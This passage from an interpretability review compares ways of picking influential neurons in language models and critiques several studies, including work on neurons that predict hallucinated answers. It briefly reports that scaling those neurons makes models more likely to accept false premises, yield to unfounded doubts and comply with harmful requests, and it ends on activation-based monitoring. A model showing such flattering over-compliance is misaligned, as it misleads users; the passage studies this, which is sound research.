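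Removing more features didn't always have a larger effect, either. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answers in the opposite direction. Testing only the full group would have understated the effect of the top-ranked features. All these results come from one layer of one model.

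### Grammar neurons chosen by their effect

Some selected neurons clearly affect the model's output. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that are involved in producing verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs. They gave the model unfinished sentences and recorded the part of speech of the next word. Then they switched off 5,228 feed-forward neurons, 1.1% of the total, and counted how often the next word changed to a different part of speech.

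On average, the part of speech changed in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when random neurons were switched off instead. The effect was largest for adjectives (59.2% against 4.1%) and smallest for nouns (22.3% against 4.9%).

The random control had the same number of neurons in each layer, so the difference isn't due to which layers the neurons are in. The difference is also much larger than in most of the experiments above.

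Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose these neurons by their estimated contribution to the model's prediction, rather than by how well their activations predict the part of speech. They estimated each neuron's contribution using gradients and kept the top 5% in each layer for each sentence. From those, they took the neurons that appeared most often for each part of speech, and used a statistical test to remove neurons that appeared about equally often for all parts of speech. The result of switching off the remaining neurons is therefore evidence that the gradient estimate works, but it leaves open how well a ranking by predictivity would have done.

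Saki Norouzi and colleagues also report that a classifier using 97 of these neurons in the last layer can identify the next word's part of speech with 91% accuracy. The classifier's input is a list of which neurons were among the top contributors for that sentence, not their activations, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well the activations predict the part of speech. Because the contributions are calculated from the word that the model is about to produce, the list may already contain information about the answer.

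The ablation switched off the neurons for all four parts of speech together, so it doesn't show that the verb neurons matter more for verbs than for nouns. It also doesn't rule out general damage, because a model that produces nonsense will often change the part of speech too. Switching off one group at a time and comparing the effects on all four parts of speech would test both.

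## Whether the selected neurons are the only ones that would do

A group of neurons can predict a label and affect the model's answers without being the only group that does. In the invented network, a researcher who selected either B or C would find that the neuron does both. The researcher would be right that the network uses that neuron, but wrong to conclude that the skill is located there.

However, a neuron that predicts the label as well as B may not be able to replace B. Neuron A, for example, can't replace it because the network doesn't use A's output.

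Work on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model, shows how much this matters in practice.

### Neurons that predict false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families for feed-forward neurons whose activity indicates that the model is giving a false answer. Each model answered each trivia question ten times, and the researchers kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer.

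They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output weights $v_i$, its share at a token is

$$\text{CETT}_i = \frac{\lVert a_i v_i \rVert}{\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j \rVert}$$

They averaged this over the tokens containing the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained an L1-penalized classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". These made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons; Gemma-3-4B had about 35.

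To test the selection, they compared the accuracy of a classifier trained on the selected neurons with that of one trained on the same number of random neurons. The table shows results for two of their four test sets, one made up of trivia questions and the other of questions about things that do not exist, such as a fictional medicine.

| Model | Trivia, random | Trivia, selected | Invented things, random | Invented things, selected |
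|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

On trivia and the two other sets of real questions, the selected neurons did 7 to 20 points better than random ones in every model. This is good evidence that they carry more information about false answers than a typical neuron does. Gao and colleagues write that the selected neurons did better in all settings, but in Llama-3.1-8B they failed on questions about invented things, with an accuracy of 43.1%. The test sets were balanced, so a badly placed threshold would normally lower accuracy only to about 50%. The relationship between the neurons and false answers may therefore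 have partly reversed.

However, random neurons are a weak comparison for a claim about location. The method selected its neurons from hundreds of thousands because they predict well, so they should beat a random group even if thousands of others are nearly as good. Comparing them with the next-best group would be more informative. Removing the 35 selected neurons from Gemma-3-4B and repeating the search would show whether another 35 can reach 76%.

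### What scaling these neurons changes

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models went along with false premises in questions, misleading information in the prompt, a user's unfounded doubts about correct answers, and harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones, which would mean rises of roughly 9 and 7 percentage points over the full range. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, giving in to doubt became more common and then less common as the factor increased.

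They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, of which inventing an answer is one example. General damage to the model is not an obvious alternative explanation, at least for the test with misleading information, because complying there means picking the option that the false text supports, and a damaged model would probably do that less often. But the main experiments didn't scale other neurons for comparison, so they don't show whether the selected ones have a special role in compliance.

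The number of neurons selected also depended on how Gao and colleagues set the strength of the L1 penalty. They chose the strength that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's trivia performance with the selected neurons suppressed. Weighting these two differently would have selected more or fewer neurons.

Finally, they applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base models from before instruction tuning. The classifiers ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance in all six models. The neurons' weights had also changed less than average during instruction tuning. Both results suggest that the signal comes from pretraining, but neither shows that these neurons are unique, because other neurons with the same signal could also have kept it through instruction tuning.

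### A five-step re-examination

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B and in MedGemma, a medical version of it. They used trivia, biomedical and general web questions, and proposed five checks for any claim that a behaviour resides in a few neurons:

1. Find the unselected neuron that correlates most strongly with each selected one. If more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value, others may carry the same signal.
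2. Repeat the selection on at least five random resamples of the training data. The average overlap between the resulting lists, measured as shared neurons divided by neurons on either list, should be at least 0.7.
3. Train the classifier again with an L2 penalty. At least half of the neurons selected under L1 should also rank among equally many top neurons under L2.
4. Intervene on the selected neurons and on random ones from the same layers.
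5. Repeat the search on other datasets and models, and count the neurons that recur.

Cavus and colleagues describe the thresholds as guidelines, not principled limits.

Detection replicated. With only two to nine selected neurons, the AUC was above chance in all six combinations of model and dataset. In Gemma it was 0.974 for biomedical questions, 0.811 for trivia and 0.628 for web questions. The neurons did much worse on the first three checks, which the researchers ran in Gemma:

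| Questions | Selected neurons | With a close correlate | Overlap between resamples | Also selected under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Altogether, 19 of the 22 selections had a close correlate. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the L1 penalty picked representatives from groups of similar neurons, and that the hallucination signal is not found only in the chosen neurons.

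That is the most likely reading, but a correlation of 0.7 is not enough to make two neurons interchangeable. If a selected neuron has correlation $r$ with the label and correlation $s$ with a second neuron, the second neuron's correlation with the label can lie anywhere between

$$rs - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad rs + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

For $r = 0.5$ and $s = 0.7$, this range runs from −0.27 to 0.97, so the second neuron might not predict the label at all. At the highest correlation in the study, 0.973, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.69, so the second neuron must predict the label to some extent. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have a close correlate, since most of them might with 348,160 candidates.

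Correlated contributions are even weaker evidence of the neurons' effects, because CETT measures only the size of a contribution. Two neurons can have identical scores and push the answer in opposite directions.

An overlap of 0.47 between resamples is also better than it may look, because it means that two lists of ten share about six neurons, whereas two random lists would almost never share any. The instability may instead come from limited data. A resample of this kind contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, so the selection could vary even if every neuron carried different information.

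The L2 comparison is similarly ambiguous, because the neurons' order depends on their scales as well as on duplication. Measuring the accuracy of the top ten L2 neurons on their own would be more direct. If they predicted false answers as accurately as the L1 selection does, they would be a working alternative.

### Neurons that recur across datasets

For the fifth check, Cavus and colleagues compared the lists for different kinds of questions. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, and the trivia and web lists shared one. The biomedical and web lists shared none, so no neuron was on all three. Four is far more than expected by chance, since random lists of eight and ten neurons would share 0.0002 on average. One neuron in layer 16 was on the trivia and biomedical lists for Gemma and also on the biomedical list for MedGemma.

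The most direct evidence that other neurons would also work comes from applying the classifiers to questions they were not trained on. The web classifier reached an AUC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, although it used none of the neurons selected for those questions. Two groups with no neurons in common can therefore both detect false biomedical answers, though the biomedical classifier did better, with an AUC of 0.969. The web classifier's threshold also transferred badly, giving a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false answers) of only 54%.

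These results fit a signal spread unevenly across many neurons, not a small fixed set of hallucination neurons that any sufficiently large dataset would reveal.

### How much the suppression result shows

Cavus and colleagues also report that the model uses the selected neurons. They set the neurons' activations to zero on 500 questions, with five random seeds, and measured the share of correct answers.

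| | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons zeroed | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

They describe the drops as significant effects that random neurons do not reproduce. In Gemma, however, the random neurons produced a drop of 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from the selected ones. On 500 questions, that difference is five answers. In MedGemma, the random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a change twice as large as that from the selected ones.

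The significance test compares the model with the selected neurons zeroed to the unchanged model, so it can't show whether zeroing other neurons would have the same effect. It is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong and tests whether more changed in one direction. The p-values are small (below 0.001 in Gemma and 0.026 in MedGemma), so zeroing the neurons probably had an effect. To show that the selected neurons matter more than others, the test would have to compare them with the random neurons question by question, ideally for many random groups.

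Even the reported p-values may be too small. MedGemma's 0.9-point drop is four or five answers out of 500, and five changes in the same direction would give an exact p-value of 0.06, so the test probably pooled the five seeds as 2,500 separate answers. If the seeds reused the same questions, those answers were not independent.

Accuracy is also an awkward measure of hallucination here, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. If suppressing the neurons made the model decline to answer instead of inventing something, accuracy would not rise. They did not measure compliance, so their result does not replicate the effect that Gao and colleagues found on it. Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, so the neurons may work best at their normal values, as many neurons would.

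There is good evidence that a few neurons in Gemma and MedGemma predict false answers, but little evidence that the models depend on these neurons more than on others. Cavus and colleagues propose a better control for future work, which is to intervene on neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. This would test whether the correlated neurons are more like C, which can do the same job, or like A, which the network does not use.

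### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

An intervention can show directly whether several groups of neurons would do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) took groups of 12 neurons and tested all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of each. It used two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, a model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed his father.

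For each question, Yavuz chose neurons by their effect on the answer rather than by how well they predict anything. He then set those neurons to the activations they have when the model is given only the first step of the question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the intermediate one. If the margin falls below zero, the model scores the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the right answer, "Scar".

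Patching all 12 neurons had this effect on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons from the same layers never did. By the usual standard, this would count as finding the responsible neurons.

The full group was rarely necessary, though. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. Yavuz then looked for minimal sets, which flip the answer but stop doing so if any neurons are left out. Yavuz found two minimal sets with no neurons in common for 3 of the 10 flipped questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. For those questions, someone could have reported either set as the one that changes the answer.

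Whether a separate set of neurons could also flip the answer depends partly on the model's confidence. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, and the 12 can be divided into four separate sets of three. If it starts at 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The neurons and their effects are the same in both cases, but they look more like a unique mechanism in the second.

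Separate minimal sets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a starting margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher one. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because the cutoff of 4 came from looking at the results. The search also covered only the 12 chosen neurons, so when it found no alternative set, there could still have been one elsewhere in the model.

Two sets of neurons that both flip the answer may not carry the same information. When Yavuz patched the 12 neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85–92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the right answer rather than supplying "Simba", and separate sets could disturb it in different ways.

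A second experiment shows that a comparison with random neurons is not enough to establish that the selected neurons carry information about the answer. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing the selected neurons carried over to new questions. But their activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with their values from other questions changed nothing. Like D in the invented network, these neurons supplied a constant that the model needed rather than information about a particular capital.

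### Whether a single neuron is the right unit

If a model spreads each feature over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, any short list of neurons for a skill will be partly arbitrary. Anthropic (2023) argued for such reasons that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. For example, one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore turned to the features of sparse autoencoders.

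In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this view rested on misread evidence. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many took it as proof that networks combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations.)

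These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how many weak activations one includes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. People who look hard for a common theme can often find one, as with the patterns found in random directions of BERT.

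In 2023, Cammarata's project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Better tools clearly explain some of the change, but the criteria also changed, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Testing what the neurons do gives stronger evidence than describing what activates them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in another Qwen model on each run, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of a neuron's influence comes from its rare strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. They still found some neurons with unrelated roles. Their result also suggests a weakness of predictivity. It counts an activation just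 above the mean as much as an extreme one, so a neuron could score well because of small differences that the model hardly uses.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled from open models, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

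Even if most neurons have one clear meaning, a skill need not be located in a few of them. For example, ten neurons could each clearly represent a positive opinion, and any five of them might be enough to classify a review. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented related concepts, but that making the model get the fact wrong usually required changing many of them.

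Clear meanings would still make the search for alternatives easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so researchers can trace a behaviour through neurons without first training an autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it makes sense to compare output weights even between layers. For the hallucination neurons, this comparison could separate correlates that add the same content to the model's computation from those that are only active at the same time. Researchers could then focus their interventions on the first group.

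## Choosing neurons by their causal effect

A predictivity ranking finds neurons that might matter, but an intervention is needed to test whether they do. A more direct approach is to rank neurons by how much the model's output changes when their activations change. Wang and colleagues ruled this out because perturbing every individual neuron is "unaffordable." Gradients can estimate every neuron's effect at once, without perturbing each one separately.

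### The cost of disturbing every neuron

Measuring the effects directly requires running the model once for each neuron on each sentence. With 36,864 neurons and the 13,470 validation sentences of SST-2, that is about 497 million runs for one soft prompt. Computing predictivity takes only 67,349 runs, one for each training and validation sentence, because a single run gives the activations of all neurons.

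Running the model 497 million times may be practical, depending on the computing time available. If a graphics card processes 1,000 sentences per second, the runs take almost six days. Using 200 sentences instead of 13,470 would cut this to about two hours. The objection that there are too many runs is therefore fairly weak for a model as small as RoBERTa-base, at least if a rough ranking is enough. It is much stronger for large models such as Llama-3.1-70B, which has 2.3 million feed-forward neurons, 62 times as many as RoBERTa-base, and needs far more computation for each run.

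### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Let $F$ be a number that summarizes the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct label word, and let $a$ be a neuron's activation at one token. The gradient $g = \partial F / \partial a$ is the rate at which $F$ changes when $a$ changes slightly. If $F$ kept changing at that rate, moving the activation from $a$ to a new value $a'$ would change $F$ by

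$$F(a') - F(a) \approx (a' - a)\,g$$

This is a first-order estimate, because it uses only the slope of $F$ at the current activation. Zeroing the neuron means setting $a' = 0$, which gives

$$F(a) - F(0) \approx a\,g$$

Activation × gradient estimates how much $F$ falls when we set the neuron's activation to zero. If we instead replace the activation, $a'$ is the neuron's activation on another input, such as a review with the opposite sentiment. Researchers call this version attribution patching.

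One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for all neurons at all tokens. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so the ranking takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per sentence instead of 36,864. The estimated effect of changing a neuron at every token is the sum of its estimates for the individual tokens.

The gradient also depends on where a neuron acts. It is exactly zero at soft-prompt tokens in the last layer, so matching the labels there does not raise a neuron's score.

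In the invented network, the score was $z = 2B + 2C - D + 0 \cdot A + 0.5$. The table shows the estimates for a positive input, with replacement activations taken from a negative input.

| Neuron | Activation, positive input | Activation, negative input | Gradient of $z$ | Change in $z$ if zeroed | Change in $z$ if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, or C | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
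| D | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

These estimates are exact, because $z$ is a weighted sum of the activations. A, B and C have the same predictivity score, but both gradient estimates separate A from the other two. The replacement estimate is also zero for D, which carries no information about the label. This estimate multiplies how much the activation differs between the inputs by how much the output depends on the activation. Predictivity measures something close to the first factor but not the second.

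### When the estimate is wrong

In a real model, $F$ rarely changes at a constant rate. Suppose the probability of the right answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $z$ depends on one neuron whose activation is 1. Here are two versions:

| | $p$ with the neuron | $p$ with it zeroed | Actual drop | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 0.4a$ | 0.599 | 0.500 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| $z = 12a - 6$ | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.030 |

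The estimate is accurate in the first version. In the second, the answer depends entirely on the neuron, but the estimate is about a thirtieth of the true effect. This is due to saturation, meaning that the probability is already so close to 1 that a slightly lower activation hardly changes it.

Choosing a different $F$ sometimes helps. If $F$ is $z$, the estimate in the second version is 12, which is exact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses a quantity of this kind, the difference between the scores of two answers before the model converts them into probabilities. With only two possible answers, saturation of $p$ shrinks every neuron's gradient by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, so it doesn't change the ranking for a single input. Saturation does affect a ranking summed over many inputs, because the inputs on which the model is confident hardly count.

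Saturation can also happen inside the network, where changing $F$ is no help. A common remedy is integrated gradients, which Dai, Dong and colleagues used in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022) to find neurons that store single facts, such as the capital of France. Instead of using one gradient, the method averages the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced steps between zero and the neuron's activation. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, write the score as

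$$\text{IG}(a) = \frac{a}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(ka/m)}{\partial a}$$

For knowledge neurons, $F$ is the probability of the correct answer, and the final list contains the neurons that score highly on the most examples.

In the saturated example, the gradients at activations of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 0.54, 3.00, 0.54 and 0.03. Their average is 1.03, close to the actual drop of 0.995. With 16 steps, the average matches the drop to three decimal places.

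For a single neuron, though, the integrated gradients score equals $F(a) - F(0)$ with enough steps, and a researcher can measure that difference directly with two runs, one normal and one with the neuron zeroed. Integrated gradients save computation only if many neurons change together, so that the same few passes score all of them.

Scaling neurons together also changes their scores when they are redundant. Suppose the output is $B + C$, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero if it is scaled separately. If both rise from zero together, the output grows until each reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so each neuron gets a score of 0.5. Scaling neurons together can therefore identify redundant neurons that ablating one at a time would miss.

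Li and Subramani used a shared path that moves from one prompt to another in five steps. They also tried a second method, relevance patching, which changes the rules for the backward pass. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons chosen by at least one method were chosen by both. A high estimated effect can therefore depend on the estimator, which is a good reason to check it with a real intervention.

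### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, ranked neurons by the absolute value of activation × gradient, with the model's loss as $F$. They took the top 10% for each task, roughly 35,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B, and zeroed them in a version of the model fine-tuned on many tasks. The average score on six classification tasks fell from 87.7 to 76.0, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 84.8. On SST-2, the score fell from 92.4 to 84.6, compared with 91.2 for random neurons.

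So the ranking picks neurons that matter more than average, though the control apparently matched only the number of neurons, not their layers. Leng and Xiong also found that training only the selected neurons raised the average classification score from 53.3 to 83.2, while training random ones raised it to 54.8. This is weaker evidence that the original model uses the selected neurons, because training changes a neuron's weights in proportion to gradients closely related to those used in the selection. The selected neurons therefore had an advantage from the start.

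The absolute value also hides the direction of the effect, so a neuron whose removal would improve the answers can rank as high as one whose removal would worsen them. Li and colleagues kept the sign and looked for both kinds of neuron in Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They turned four tasks, including sentiment classification, into questions with four options. Each question came in three versions with the options in a different order, to reduce the influence of lucky guesses. They used integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the probability of the right option. They selected neurons using five questions per task and tested them on 100.

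To damage performance, they zeroed helpful neurons, doubled the activations of hindering ones, or did both, changing 100 neurons in total. To improve performance, they did the reverse. The table shows the average changes in Llama-2-7B's accuracy, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

| Neurons changed | Loss when damaging | Gain when improving |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 42.1% | 14.3% |
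| Hindering only | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Best mix of both | 51.4% | 16.7% |
| Chosen by the knowledge-neuron method | 12.8% | 6.0% |
| Random | none | 0.7% |

The effects are real, and large for a set of only 100 neurons, about 0.03% of the total. The most active neurons, another control, had almost no effect. The comparison with knowledge neurons is less informative because that method was designed for single facts rather than whole tasks.

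The advantage of the mix is also less certain than it looks, because Li and colleagues tried different proportions of helpful and hindering neurons in steps of 10% and reported the best result. If those proportions included 0% and 100%, the mix could not have done worse than either group alone. Choosing the proportion on one set of questions and testing it on another would give a fairer comparison.

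A neuron that "hinders" a task may still contribute to the skill. In the invented network, D lowers every input's score, so it hinders positive answers and helps negative ones. If most of the examples used for selection were positive, D would look harmful even though the network needs it. This is hard to rule out with only five questions. A neuron's role can also vary by task, and Li and colleagues found neurons that helped with one task and hindered another.

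### Which neurons belong to which task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* also examined how much its 46 tasks share such neurons, in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each pair, the researchers multiplied the difference between a neuron's two activations by the gradient. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

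The tasks fall into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For two tasks in the same domain, 12.9% of the neurons selected for either task were selected for both, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Shared vocabulary could explain some of this difference but probably not all of it, because the neurons selected for the three kinds of reasoning did not form separate groups in GPT-2, a much weaker model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones.

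To test the neurons' effects, the same study took neurons selected for one task and, while the model did another, gave them the activations they would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. The main test had no random-neuron control, so it doesn't show what changing an arbitrary group of neurons would do. Neurons selected for other domains are arguably a stricter control, since they matter for some task. The effect also varied by domain. For social reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

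The size of the drop depends heavily on the intervention. The researchers repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. These are the drops within each domain, in percentage points:

| Domain | Activations from the other prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

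Activations from the other prompt remove information and also push the model towards the other answer. Much of the headline effect therefore shows that the neurons can cause wrong answers, and the model can often answer correctly without them. The effect remains specific to the domain under all three interventions, since mean and zero ablation lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points.

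To select neurons for a task, Li and Subramani found the top 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples and kept those that appeared in at least half of the lists. They then zeroed these neurons on 200 other examples of the same task. In this test, neurons were far more specific to their task than whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The one exception was the task of working out which of two people received something, where zeroing the selected neurons left accuracy unchanged.

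The random control matched the number of neurons but not their layers, though the comparison between tasks partly makes up for this.

For a typical task, however, the shared neurons made up only about 4% of the neurons on each example's list, compared with 89% for heads and blocks under the same estimation method. In models with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, that is about 900 to 1,400 shared neurons out of 23,000 to 35,000 per example. A list of task neurons may therefore describe what the examples have in common but leave out most of what the model does on any one of them. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

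### Eight ways to score a neuron

Shilov and colleagues started with ordinary text rather than tasks. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the text, recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for every prompt, and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested the groups on new prompts by actually zeroing neurons. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if, in at least one layer, it passed the necessity and sufficiency tests described earlier.

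With up to 128 neurons per group, the search found groups that explained 10.3% of prompts. It found none for the rest, though such groups could still exist.

In a smaller run, they compared eight scores for choosing neurons. Here $|a|$ is the size of the activation, and the gradient is of the log-probability of the model's top prediction unless stated otherwise.

| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
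| $\lvert a\rvert$ × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardized $\lvert a\rvert$ × gradient | 9.04% |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ × gradient for the word that actually came next | 8.88% |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ × gradient for the margin between the top two words | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ × length of the output weights | 2.74% |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized $\lvert a\rvert$ alone | 2.53% |
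| Control: neurons shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

Every score that used a gradient did much better than any that didn't. Multiplying the gradient by the activation also helped, which makes sense because the test zeroed neurons, and activation × gradient estimates the effect of zeroing. The gradient alone is closer to an estimate of the effect of adding equally strong noise to each neuron, whatever its activation.

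Scores based on activation alone did no better than the shuffled control. The shuffling used neurons from groups that had already explained at least one prompt, so the control still consisted of influential neurons in the wrong combinations, which made it harder to beat.

None of the eight scores measures predictivity, which is how closely a neuron's activation tracks a label over thousands of prompts. The comparison shows that a large activation on one prompt is a poor guide to influence, but it doesn't test a predictivity ranking. The experiments that ranked units by information gain and by ablation come closer to doing so, and their results varied by model.

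The gradient score also found neurons that other researchers had identified by a different causal method. Layer 18 has 28 neurons known to carry out addition, and 17 of them were among the 40 with the highest average scores on addition problems. For questions about weekdays, the overlap was 14 out of 15.

### A practical order of work

Cheap scores and real interventions work best in sequence. For a task like sentiment classification, a reasonable order is:

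1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts: one for ranking neurons, one for choosing the size of the group and the strength of the intervention, and one for the final test.
2. Compute both predictivity and a signed gradient estimate, and shortlist the top neurons from each. A neuron that ranks high only on predictivity may be unused, like A, or its gradient may be small because of saturation or substitutes. A neuron that ranks high only on activation × gradient may be a constant that the model needs, like D.
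3. Zero the shortlisted neurons one at a time and then in growing groups, and repeat the test with replacement activations. If the two disagree, as they did in Qwen2.5-32B, the neurons may be able to change the answer without being necessary for it.
4. Compare the selected group with random groups from the same layers and with the next-best neurons, since another set may work equally well.
5. Run the same interventions on other tasks, including one that is about as fragile as the first.

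These tests take little compute. Testing 500 neurons one at a time on 200 reviews takes 100,000 runs of the model. Comparing the selected group with 99 random ones takes another 20,000 for each group size, or 100,000 for five sizes. At 1,000 runs per second, a model like RoBERTa-base finishes all 200,000 in less than four minutes.

Selecting neurons by gradient requires an output $F$ to differentiate. If the property of interest is something the model never states, such as whether its own answer is false, there may be no obvious $F$ whose gradient would find the right neurons. Predictivity needs only labels and activations, so it is still useful as a first step. It also keeps all the copies of a signal, even if removing any one of them has no effect.

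Predictivity can be useful even without showing that the model uses the neurons. Wang and colleagues wanted to predict whether a soft prompt trained for one task would work on another. An earlier method based this prediction on how many neurons both prompts activate. Counting only the 20% of neurons most predictive for the target task raised the correlation with actual transfer from 0.53 to 0.71.

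The clearest case is monitoring, where someone wants to flag certain inputs or answers while a model runs. This requires an activation that reliably indicates them, whether or not the model uses it. A would be as good a monitor as B, while D would be useless despite its effect on the output. Checking one activation against a threshold also adds almost no computation and requires no backward pass. A monitor does need to be tested on the kind of data it will be used on, because a unit's relationship to the label can reverse on new data, as it did with the internet records.
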